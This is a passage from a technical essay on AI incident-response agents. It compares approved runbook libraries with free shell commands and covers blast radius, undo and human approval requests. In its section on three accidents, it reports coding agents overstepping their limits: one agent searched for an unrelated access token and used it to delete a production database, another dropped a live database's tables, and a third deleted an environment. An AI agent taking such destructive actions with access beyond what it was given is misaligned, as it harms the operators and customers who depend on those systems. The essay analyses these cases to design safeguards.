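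Only one comparison here includes repairs. In it, Stratus diagnosed fewer problems than Claude Code with the same model but repaired slightly more of them, 78.5% against 75.6%. Clark and colleagues attribute this to Stratus's ability to undo a failed repair and try again. The difference is small, and it reversed when they added disturbances, with Claude Code repairing 76.3% and Stratus 61.1%. Still, recovering well from mistakes can evidently make up for some wrong diagnoses, at least on a test system.

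Stratus needed an average of 1.88 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. Each extra attempt is a risk on a live system. An agent that diagnoses correctly therefore makes about half as many changes to a failing service, whichever kind of tool it uses to make them.

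## How many incidents an approved library can fix

An agent limited to approved repairs may diagnose an outage correctly but be unable to fix it, as happened with AWS's agent when its list left out firewall rules. How often this happens depends on how many outages resemble earlier ones and how well the team maintains its library of approved repairs.

### How often incidents come back

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied a year's 653 incidents in the Microsoft service that delivers about 150 billion emails a day (*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*). In 163 of them (25%), the cause was of a kind the team had not seen before, so no troubleshooting guide covered it. These included two of the most severe outages, one caused by a bad certificate and the other by an attack.

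A library could have covered at most about the other 75% that year, even if the team had written a runbook after each new kind of incident. The team would also have had to write the runbooks quickly, because 93.8% of repeats of a cause came within 20 days. One kind of invalid customer setting held up mail 11 times in 15 days. A team that updates its library once a quarter would miss most of these repeats.

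An incident can recur quickly because nobody has removed its cause yet. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that changes engineers make after an incident tend to take longer than their other changes, partly because the work competes for developers' time. Engineers forget some of these changes and only partly finish others. A permanent fix is better than a runbook because it removes the need for one, but a runbook can help in the meantime.

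Newer evidence from Meta shows that repeat incidents are rarely identical. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring failure in which the servers that run Meta's models reject requests and crash. The checks for telling causes apart stayed useful across incidents, but the affected service, recent changes and traffic source differed each time. A runbook with parameters can handle a different service, but not a different cause behind the same symptom, which may need a different repair.

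### Why each further runbook buys less

A made-up example shows how coverage grows with the size of a library. Suppose a company has 1,000 kinds of incident, and the $k$-th most common kind occurs in proportion to $1/k$, so the second is half as common as the first and the tenth a tenth as common. If the team writes runbooks for the $n$ commonest kinds, and every runbook works, the library covers this share of all incidents:

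$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}}$$

The bottom line comes to about 7.49. The last column of the table assumes that the company has 1,000 incidents a year.

| Runbooks | Share of incidents covered | How often the team uses the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 13 times a year |
| 50 | 60% | 2.7 times a year |
| 100 | 69% | 1.3 times a year |
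| 200 | 79% | Once in 18 months |
| 400 | 88% | Once in 3 years |

Each doubling of the library adds about nine percentage points but requires writing twice as many runbooks as the doubling before. With 100 incidents a year instead of 1,000, the team would use its 200th runbook about once in 15 years, by which time the service it repairs would probably no longer exist. A large cloud provider can therefore justify a much longer library than the online shop.

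Real incidents need not follow this pattern. The share of incidents a library covers also doesn't measure the share of harm it covers, because the uncovered incidents may be the worst ones. Nobody has rehearsed them, and engineers have to work out both the cause and the repair while users wait. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Microsoft mitigated severe incidents about 2.3 times faster when a troubleshooting guide was linked to the incident. If the 21% of incidents outside a 200-runbook library took 2.3 times as long as the rest, they would account for nearly two fifths of the total time to mitigation.

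Incidents without a guide take up more than their share of the time, whether they last longer because they lack a guide or because they are harder. The ratio doesn't prove that guides save time, since engineers tend to write guides for problems they already understand.

### A restart does not need to match the cause

The calculation assumes one runbook for each kind of incident. A rollback or a restart works on many kinds, so a handful of generic mitigations could cover far more incidents than the first few rows of the table suggest. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. Of the severe incidents it studied at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, bugs in code caused 21.5%, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code.

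Newer figures come from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. It credited each fix to the first action that worked. The two studies use different categories, so some cells in the table have no counterpart.

| What ended the incident | Generative-AI services, 2020–24 | AI model serving, 2025 |
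|---|---|---|
| Rolling back a release or configuration | 15.2% | Not listed |
| Adding capacity | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Restarting | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Moving traffic elsewhere | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Changing a setting | 13.0% | Counted with code changes |
| Changing code | 7.6% | 28.2%, including settings |
| Improvised steps | 22.4% | Not listed |
| A customer or partner acted | 10.0% | Not listed |
| Deleting a deployment | Not listed | 0.6% |
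| No repair needed | 19.7% | 48.1% |

In the earlier period, the four generic mitigations at the top of the table ended 27% of incidents, or 34% of those that needed a repair. A library that could also change settings would have ended about 50% of those that needed a repair. In 2025, capacity changes, restarts and traffic changes ended 36 of the 81 incidents that needed a repair, or 44%. Some of the code and configuration changes may also have been rollbacks. A short list of generic repairs would therefore have covered about a third to a half of the severe incidents that needed one.

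The studies record what engineers did, which may not be the only fix that would have worked. An engineer who wrote a code change might have ended the outage sooner with a rollback. Both studies also cover AI services at one company, where a shortage of specialised chips is a common problem. In Microsoft's other cloud services, Chen, Yan and colleagues found that engineers ended 54.7% of severe incidents with improvised steps, which leaves fewer for a standard list to fix. In one such incident, a user had bypassed a limit on request size, and engineers blocked the user, turned on a request header check and enforced a maximum.

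Nearly half of the 2025 incidents needed no repair, because the fault passed or the service recovered on its own. An agent that always picks an action from its approved list would have changed services that were about to recover. An agent with a shell could make the same mistake, so both kinds need to be allowed to wait.

### The restart that failed

Even when a library contains the right repair, the agent can choose a different one. In the outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas simulate, the agent picks a restart from Google's closed set of standard mitigations, which also includes rollback. The engineer approves the restart, but it fails.

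The agent then notices that the failing program is the only unhealthy one in its cell, a group of machines that Google manages together. This suggests that the fault is in the program or its configuration, not in the machines. The engineer points the agent to the program's source code, and in under two minutes the agent finds a logic error in a recent configuration push. It writes a code change that reverts the configuration and adds a safeguard. The service recovers once the engineer approves the change and the automated rollout is under way.

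Reverting a bad configuration is a kind of rollback, so the closed set arguably covered this incident from the start. Coverage is therefore the maximum number of incidents an agent can fix with approved repairs, and the agent reaches that number only if it picks the right repair each time. The safeguard was new code, which no set of approved repairs could have contained. Google's design allows such changes because the agent can propose any code, which an engineer reviews before release. This is slower than running a command on the live system, but it lets an agent fix incidents that a short list of repairs doesn't cover.

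### How guides go out of date

The coverage table is also based on the assumption that every runbook works. Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, which over 60,000 people use each month. Unnikrishnan and colleagues cite an internal study of these users' complaints. Of the complaints, 32% were about missing information, 13% about broken links and 11% about incorrect instructions.

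Some guides were never complete, and others fall behind the system they describe. At Microsoft's email service, engineers added a dashboard table showing which errors caused a certain alert, but the guide for that alert did not mention the table at first, so engineers who followed the guide took more steps than necessary.

Software can find some of these defects. Mao and colleagues had two researchers and two engineers mark the defects in the 92 guides they examined for StepFly, and built a tool called TSG Mentor to find the same kinds of defect. About 85% of the defects it flagged were real, and it found 78% of the real ones. But it checks for problems in the writing, such as an unclear next step or a missing parameter, so it could pass a clearly written guide to a system that has since changed.

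### Guides drafted by language models

Language models reduce the work of writing guides, which could make less common incidents worth covering. FixItFlow, which Unnikrishnan and colleagues built, drafts guides from records of resolved incidents that have at least six comments from engineers. It strips out automated messages, summarises each incident and groups similar ones, then writes a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation.

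To stop the model from inventing commands, the researchers allow only commands that match an engineer's comment character for character. If an engineer wrote "restarted the service" without giving the command, the guide describes the restart but gives no command.

Of 26 engineers who rated FixItFlow's guides, 61.5% found them clear, but only 42.3% found them factually accurate, 23.1% complete and 19.2% satisfactory overall. Thirteen engineers were asked whether they would adopt a guide after minor edits. Their average answer was 0.23, which fits three saying yes and ten saying no if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The 2.3-fold difference in mitigation time concerns incidents that had guides and does not come from a trial of FixItFlow's guides.

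The copying rule may explain part of this. It rules out invented commands, but an engineer's comment may contain a real command that did not help, or one that names a server that no longer exists. The rule also leaves gaps where engineers did not record the commands they ran.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed eight AWS engineers through 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. Its agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. For the first eight weeks, one agent read the team's runbooks and commented on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. For the remaining nine weeks, after an engineer closed a ticket, a second agent also compared what the engineers had done with what the runbooks advised, and suggested runbook edits for them to accept or reject.

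The audit did not lead to more runbook updates. The weekly figures add up to 28 before it began and 21 afterwards, although tickets doubled from 77 to 155. (Elsewhere D'Antonio and Xie give 28 updates for the whole study.) They see a downward trend in the time to resolve tickets, but by their own figures automated alerts took an average of 4.2 days to resolve before the audit and 4.7 days after it began. There was no comparison group. Engineers documented less per ticket in the busiest weeks, so the audit may have competed with incidents for their time.

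The review caught mistakes. An engineer once rejected a proposed step that checked a log file the service did not have. The agent had apparently taken the step from another service's runbook. When a faulty internal library caused an incident that no runbook covered, the agent offered a loosely related guide to dependency problems. An engineer solved the incident by intuition and wrote a runbook for it. Meanwhile, the documentation grew by a third, to about 82,000 words, and nothing in the system removed old advice.

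### Agents that learn from their own repairs

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes SDO, a system in which the agent that has just solved an incident writes a playbook while it still has the details in its context. The playbook has instructions for recognising and repairing the fault, along with scripts for inspecting the system. Placeholders replace the names of particular services. The agent also writes a detector, an ordinary program that looks for the same fault and runs without a language model. One detector looks for deployments that refer to a ConfigMap that doesn't exist, and passes the names of both to the agent with the matching playbook.

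Li and colleagues trained SDO on 50 incidents in test applications and then froze what it had learned. On 30 new incidents with familiar causes, it took a median of 282 seconds, compared with 584 for the same agent without playbooks. It fully resolved 60% of them, compared with 63% without playbooks. On 30 incidents with unfamiliar causes, the playbooks made no real difference to speed or success. Detectors suggested an irrelevant playbook in nine of those 30, and the agent checked and discarded it each time.

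The form of the library matters as well as its size. In a longer test of 200 incidents, an agent that could read summaries and full records of all its past incidents resolved 31.8%, while an agent with no memory resolved 62.7%. The first record that looked similar tended to make the agent focus on the wrong cause.

SDO never deletes a playbook for lack of use. Li and colleagues reason that an agent would find a once-a-year fault the hardest to work out again. This makes sense for instructions that an agent checks against the live system before following them. An executable runbook that has gone unused for a year is riskier because its steps run as written, so the team has to keep testing it.

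SDO's playbooks also lack the human approval that people who favour fixed lists want. The system checks that a detector compiles and that the playbooks it names exist, then saves both. Engineers can read and edit them, but nobody has to. Meta is stricter. When Diviner's reviewers find a gap, the system proposes a change to one of its skills and replays past incidents with the old and new versions on the same saved evidence. The skill's owner then approves or rejects the change. More than 100 such rounds produced about 30 proposed new skills. Diviner only investigates, so a bad skill wastes time, whereas a bad repair can cause an outage. Replaying saved evidence can't show what a repair would have done, so a new repair also needs a trial on a test system.

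### Adding the ConfigMap repair to the library

Suppose the shop's agent ended the `checkout` outage with two freely written commands, a patch and a restart. Saving them from the log unchanged would produce a runbook that sets the cache to 256 MiB. That runbook would be useless for any other setting and wrong once the team chose a different cache size.

The general repair is to put back the value that the team last reviewed. The next morning, the agent drafts a runbook called `restore-configmap`, which takes the name of a service, the name of a ConfigMap and the settings to restore:

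1. It confirms that the repository has a copy of the ConfigMap and that no release is in progress.
2. It saves the live copy.
3. It replaces the named settings with the repository's values and leaves the others alone.
4. It restarts the service and watches the pods.
5. If the pods are still crashing after five minutes, it puts the saved copy back and reports that it failed.

Whoever starts this runbook can name a setting but can't supply a value, so the runbook allows much less than the `kubectl patch` command it came from. The engineer who reviews the draft should ask why it doesn't restore the whole file, which would be shorter. Doing so could undo a change made by hand in the middle of a new outage, such as a timeout that a colleague raised during an earlier emergency and hasn't yet updated in the repository. The engineer then tests the runbook on a small cluster with an oversized cache,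 with a setting that the repository lacks, and with a fault that the restore doesn't fix.

The team should finish this within days, because Microsoft's incidents tended to recur soon. It can also add a detector like SDO's, which compares the live ConfigMaps with the repository every minute or two. On the night of the outage, this would have flagged the edit at 02:48, about ten minutes before the first pod crashed. It would also flag every deliberate emergency change, so its alerts should prompt the agent to investigate rather than start the runbook.

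## Whether limiting commands limits the damage

The blast radius $B(s)$ is the worst harm among the actions in $R$, so removing actions from $R$ can't raise it, but lowers it only if the worst action is among those removed. A list of five repairs that includes the most harmful action has the same blast radius as a shell. People who favour approved actions expect the `restore-configmap` runbook to do less damage than the `kubectl patch` command it came from because it allows far fewer changes, and the formula only partly supports that expectation.

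### A runbook that can empty the fleet

Suppose a company runs a service on 400 identical servers, each able to answer 100 requests a second. In the busiest hour 30,000 requests arrive every second, so the service needs 300 servers. Engineers have written, tested and approved a runbook called `remove-servers`, which takes machines out of service. Its only parameter is $n$, the number to remove. In the busiest hour, the share of requests that fail afterwards is

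$$h(n) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{100 \times (400 - n)}{30{,}000}\right)$$

No requests fail until $n$ passes 100. At 200, a third of them fail, and at 400 they all do. A real service would probably do worse, because overloaded servers tend to slow down or crash.

If nothing limits $n$, the runbook can remove any number of servers up to all 400, and the engineers have probably tried it only with small numbers. Its blast radius is the harm at $n = 400$, a total outage. An agent with a shell and permission to remove the same servers could do no more harm to this service, though it might do more elsewhere, such as deleting a database, which the runbook can't do.

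The company could cap each run at 5% of the fleet, or 20 servers. It could also block any run that would leave fewer than 330 servers, the 300 it needs plus a 10% reserve.

| Request in the busiest hour | No cap | Cap of 20 servers a run | Cap and minimum of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 servers | 380 left, no harm | 380 left, no harm | 380 left, no harm |
| 200, a typing mistake for 20 | 200 left, 33% of requests fail | Refused | Refused |
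| 400 | None left, all requests fail | Refused | Refused |
| 20 servers, six times in a row | 280 left, 7% of requests fail | 280 left, 7% of requests fail | Fourth run refused, 340 left, no harm |

The cap protects against a single bad number but not against repeated runs, and twenty runs would still empty the fleet. An agent could plausibly do this if it removes servers because they look unhealthy when the real fault is in a database they all use. Each removal makes the remaining servers busier, so they look unhealthy too, and the agent keeps removing them until the minimum stops it.

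Neither protection requires the agent to choose from a list. A capacity check written into a runbook applies only when the runbook is used, but a check performed by the platform that manages the servers also applies to shell commands. However, cloud permissions rarely limit values, so a narrow tool is often the easiest place to set such a limit.

### An established playbook and a wrong input

On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer was helping investigate why the billing system for S3, Amazon's file-storage service, was slow. The engineer was authorised and, following an established playbook, ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

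Those servers supported two other parts of S3, the index that records where every stored object is and the system that assigns space to new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. Until the index came back, S3 could not serve requests in its Northern Virginia region, which also disrupted other AWS services that relied on it there, including the launch of new servers. S3 was operating normally again at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

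An approved command can become more dangerous as the system around it changes, even if its code stays the same. AWS had routinely removed servers since it launched S3, but it had not completely restarted the index in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than the team expected. The same mistake in an earlier year would probably have caused a shorter outage.

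AWS kept the tool but changed it to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum. AWS also began auditing its other tools for similar checks. The check on each subsystem matters because a cap on the whole fleet would not prevent this kind of failure. If 15 of the 400 servers in the invented example held an index that the rest needed, one run of `remove-servers` could remove all 15 and stay within the 5% cap.

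An agent that fills in the same parameter could make the same mistake as the engineer. The S3 outage is therefore good evidence that a vetted procedure needs limits on its inputs, but it doesn't show that the engineer would have been safer typing commands freely.

### Actions that are safe only sometimes

The harm an action does also depends on the state of the system. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas warn, for example, about a rollback during a configuration push. Suppose version 88 of a program understands a new setting and version 87 doesn't. An agent could roll back to version 87 without trouble before the new configuration goes out, but if the configuration has already reached half the servers, version 87 may crash on those servers because it can't read the file.

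The risk of draining a region also depends on traffic. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that draining one of Google's cells may be low-risk in normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak. Suppose a company has three regions that can each carry 100 units of traffic. At night each carries 40, so draining one leaves 120 units on two regions that can carry 200. At the peak each carries 80, and the same drain puts 240 units on those two regions. Both become overloaded, and an outage in one region spreads to all three.

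Even the minimum-capacity check can go wrong in this way. Suppose it sets the minimum from current traffic, and at night only 12,000 requests arrive each second. The service then needs 120 servers, and a reserve of a tenth makes the minimum 132. Thirteen runs of `remove-servers` would pass the check and leave 140 servers. If nobody restores the removed servers before the busiest hour, 53% of requests will fail. The check needs to base its minimum on the highest traffic expected before the company can restore the servers.

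An allowlist that engineers fix in advance permits the same actions in every state. To account for the state, software has to check it just before the action, as Google's Actus does, which makes $R$ depend on $s$. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a strict version of this check from Prisma, a company that makes database tools. In the newest release of Prisma's software, every planned change to a database's structure specifies the exact version it starts from and will not run on a database at any other version.

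This works well for a database structure because one version marker describes all the state that matters. A live service has no such marker, so engineers have to work out which conditions make a rollback dangerous and write a check for each. They can miss a condition as easily as they can leave a repair off a list.

### Permitted steps that collide

Two agents can do harm with steps that would each be fine alone. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on one virtual machine. The first wants to destroy it permanently, and the second wants to replace it with a fresh one. If the second agent's destroy command arrives first, the first agent's command fails because the machine is already gone. The second agent then creates the replacement, and the first agent retries and destroys it. In the opposite order, the machine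 survives although the first agent wanted it gone.

Each command is valid, each agent has permission to send it, and an allowlist that includes `destroy` and `create` would permit every step. The error message makes things worse because it shows the first agent that its command failed but not that another agent has a conflicting plan.

Capacity checks can fail in the same way. Suppose 360 servers remain in the fleet and two agents each ask to remove 20. If both checks run before either removal, both pass because each removal alone would leave 340, and the fleet drops to 320. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, which intercepts commands on their way to the cloud provider and reserves the capacity each one will use. It would count the first 20 servers as already gone and refuse the second agent's request. They have tested it only on a sample of Azure operations. Because CloudWeaver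 works below the agent's tools, it could protect a system from both free commands and runbooks.

### Three accidents with coding agents

The best-known cases of agents destroying live systems involve coding agents, which write and test software for developers. The three agents below had the kind of access that a free-command incident agent needs, though none was responding to an outage.

On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to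 send a deletion request to Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, in a post quoted by The Daily WTF, explained that the company had created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything.

Early reports, including one from Tom's Hardware, said the backups were lost too. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware later confirmed. Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made on Railway's website, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

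Narrower credentials would have prevented this accident. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. An allowlist would have worked only if the agent had no other way to send a request. Railway offers agents a set of predefined tools, but an agent with a shell and a powerful token on the same disk can bypass them. A backup limited the loss to an outage.

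In the second case, in late July, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a planning command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Older versions of Prisma make this comparison using a disposable "shadow" database, which they empty first. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database.

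AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the accident to 28 July 2026 and records that Prisma dropped all 22 tables, while Madden describes empty tables. Antipov's Russian report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), explains the difference by reporting that Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of files, which left most tables empty and two missing. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

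An allowlist of commands could easily have let this through, because a command called `diff` looks like a read. As in the S3 outage, the harm came from one wrong input to a legitimate tool. Either a narrow tool that always created its own shadow database or read-only credentials for the live database would have prevented it. Madden blames accidents like this on tools rather than agents. The new version of Prisma plans changes without a shadow database and has no command that resets everything. Madden's company sells this remedy, but it concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly.

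In the third case, an AWS service was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

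Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one region. CRN quotes Amazon as saying the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its length. It said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage, and no published evidence shows which account is correct.

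The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Amazon's is about what the role allowed ($C$), and the newspaper's is about which of the allowed actions the agent picked. By Amazon's account, narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. If the newspaper is right, an allowlist without an operation for deleting environments would have prevented it too. A backup might not have helped much, because nobody reported lost data and the delay may have come from rebuilding the service.

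Restricting the agent's credentials would have worked as a safeguard in all three cases. Filters that match command text are unreliable, so a team shouldn't rely on one to make up for broad permissions. An agent might also follow misleading instructions in logs, which is another reason to limit what it can do.

These accidents show how large the harm can be but not how often it happens, since nobody counts the sessions in which a coding agent with the same access caused no damage. The press is also more likely to cover a deletion by an AI than one by an engineer. Incident-response agents may have fewer accidents than coding agents because they are designed for production, or more because they work on production systems all the time.

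### Undoing a repair that fails

A builder can also leave the agent free to try repairs and reverse the ones that fail. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give this idea a precise form for their agent Stratus. They first define how bad the state of a system is:

$$\mu = w_1 \times \text{alerts} + w_2 \times \text{broken service targets} + w_3 \times \text{unhealthy machines}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Stratus then makes each repair in a batch of at most 20 commands:

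1. It records the state before the first command.
2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the last.

A repair may temporarily make things worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps it. In another, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Between batches, the severity can never exceed its value at the start of the incident, because Stratus keeps a batch only if the severity ends no higher than it was before the batch, and otherwise returns it to that value.

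This guarantee holds only if Stratus has exclusive access to the system and undo works perfectly. Stratus therefore refuses any action it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice and that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

On two sets of test incidents, Stratus succeeded at repairs at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues consider undo and retry essential to this result. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, lists rolling back agents' actions among useful practices but notes that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

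The rule would also have gaps even if undo worked perfectly. Customers experience the severity of 30 while the faulty version is running, so undo shortens the harm but does not reduce its peak. Stratus keeps changes that do not affect the severity, so useless changes can accumulate. Most seriously, the formula counts only what the monitoring detects. If an agent deleted old customer records that no alert covered, the severity would stay the same, and only Stratus's refusal of irreversible actions could prevent the deletion.

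### What undo cannot restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A message to customers fails the third condition as soon as somebody reads it, and a payment fails it once it reaches another company. Restarting a program fails the first condition because it loses whatever the program held only in memory.

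Undo can also destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later legitimate change to it, then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text but erased the later change. A method that merged the versions kept the later change when it was in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Removing a database table that an agent created makes the database look as it did before, but also deletes any rows others have added to the table since. During an outage, engineers and automatic systems may all be changing the same service, so an incident agent will often face this problem.

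Few agents can undo their actions, so the damage can be permanent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback their rarest capability, and reversing an effect on the outside world is rarer still. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

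A team could let an agent make any change it can undo and have it ask before making others. This may not reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing ordinary office and customer-service tasks. It would have stopped for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that asks before every change. Unlike the simpler rule, theirs also stops some web requests that could leak data the agent has read. The ratings of which actions can be undone are also uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 matched the original list.

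Agreeing on the worst actions is easier. AWS's and Azure's incident agents both refuse to delete resources, which removes many of the irreversible actions from $R$ while leaving a wide choice of repairs. But the S3 outage began with an action that AWS could reverse, and reversing it took over four hours because nobody had practised a full restart at that size. A team that relies on reversing actions has to rehearse and time the process.

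### The checkout outage with a second service

Every version of the shop's outage ended when somebody set the cache back to 256 MiB in the shared ConfigMap. Suppose a second service, `payments`, reads the same ConfigMap. It sends the day's charges to the bank every night, and the bank accepts them until 06:00. Each of its pods can use up to 4 GiB of memory.

At 02:48, `payments` was running slowly and would not have finished until about 09:00. A colleague raised the cache size to 2 GiB so that `payments` would finish by 05:00, without realising that `checkout` used the same setting. The change fixed `payments` but caused a fault in `checkout`.

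The agent with free commands patches the ConfigMap at 03:09 and restarts `checkout`, and customers can pay again at 03:14. But `payments` rereads its settings while it runs, so its cache shrinks too and it slows down again. No alert goes off until `payments` misses the bank's deadline. By then, restoring the 2 GiB setting can't stop the shop's money from arriving a day late.

The engineer in the first version would have done the same harm by hand, and so would the `restore-configmap` runbook, which writes the same value and watches only the pods of the service it restarts. Stratus's rule would also have kept the change, because the alerts for `checkout` cleared and `payments` had not raised any. All these designs permit the action, and none checks which other services depend on the setting.

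The free agent could have found which services read the ConfigMap by searching the deployments for its name. It could then have made a copy for `checkout` with a 256 MiB cache and left the original alone, a repair that no runbook in the shop's library contains. But nothing required this search, and the agent might skip it again on another night. The shop can add a runbook step that lists every service reading a ConfigMap and stops if there is more than one. That check would run every time, but on this night it would have blocked the repair and left customers unable to pay until the engineer stepped in.

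## What a human reviewer can check

An engineer who had to approve the last repair could have got the shop's money to the bank on time only if she knew that `payments` read the same setting as `checkout`. Whether she finds out depends on what the approval request shows her and how much time she has to investigate.

### Two requests for one repair

Suppose the shared ConfigMap has the name `shop-settings`. An agent limited to runbooks would send the engineer something like this:

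```
Run approved runbook: restore-configmap
  service:    checkout
  configmap:  shop-settings
  settings:   cache_size
```

An agent that writes its own commands would send this:

```
kubectl patch configmap shop-settings --type merge \
  -p '{"data":{"cache_size":"256Mi"}}'
kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout
```

The runbook request doesn't contain the new value, because the runbook looks it up in the repository. The engineer has to trust that the value there is right, but she doesn't have to read any syntax, and her colleagues have already tested the step that undoes a failed repair. The `kubectl` request shows the new value, so she could catch a slip such as 256Gi, but it doesn't restore the old value if the repair fails.

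Both requests name `checkout`, and neither names `payments`. If she approves either one at 03:11, the shop misses the bank's deadline.

A dry run helps a little. It would show `cache_size` going from 2 GiB to 256 MiB, and she might wonder why somebody had raised it in the middle of the night. But a Kubernetes dry run reports only what happens to the object that the command changes, and the `payments` deployment stays exactly as it was. Google wants its required dry runs to predict an action's blast radius as well, which takes a further step: finding out who uses the object. If the shop searched its deployments for the ConfigMap's name before every request, it could add two lines to either one:

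```
cache_size: 2Gi -> 256Mi  (last edited by hand at 02:48)
Also read by: payments
```

After reading those lines, she would probably phone the colleague who made the edit. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes the same hazard in security work, where a model's patch satisfies the hardening rules but breaks a connection that another service needs. It proposes the same kind of remedy, a map of which services depend on which. Such a map can have gaps. For example, the shop's search would miss a program that fetches the ConfigMap directly from the Kubernetes API.

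### What she can check in a minute

An approval request can also contain a whole script or a pull request, which is a proposed change to stored files that a colleague reviews before anyone applies it. The table assumes that a tired engineer has about a minute to review a request with nothing attached.

| What she sees | What she can check | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook name and parameters | Whether it targets the failing service, and whether this kind of repair fits the symptoms | The steps, the values the runbook looks up, and that it still suits the system |
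| Single command | The target, the new value, and whether it deletes anything | That nothing else relies on the target |
| Script of several steps | Its general purpose, and any obviously dangerous line | Loops, variables, and what happens after a step fails |
| Pull request with a diff (the lines removed and added) | The exact lines that change, and whether the tests passed | That the live system matches the files, and what the release will do |

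When an agent proposes a runbook, the reviewer mainly has to decide whether that repair suits the outage, and a more detailed request can help. In *ARBITER* (2026), a research system for repairing Kubernetes services, each action comes with its preconditions, the effect the agent expects, a limit on its size and the condition for undoing it. The reviewer can compare the expected effect with the graphs on her screen, although it is only a prediction.

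Scripts are the hardest to judge, because what they do often depends on values that aren't in the text. In *ShellVis* (2026), seven experienced shell users worked on a faulty script that deletes the user directories named in a file. The file had a blank line, and a deletion command with an empty name can delete the folder that holds every user's directory. Three participants said they normally put `echo` in front of dangerous commands, so that the shell prints each command instead of running it. All seven liked a tool that ran the script on a protected copy of the files and showed what each line changed. The tool could not preview requests sent over a network, which is how `kubectl` does all its work, so a preview of a cluster repair has to come from the cluster's own dry run.

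A short command can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, the user saw a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Approval prompts that gave the user too little information contributed to the misuse in 31 of the reports.

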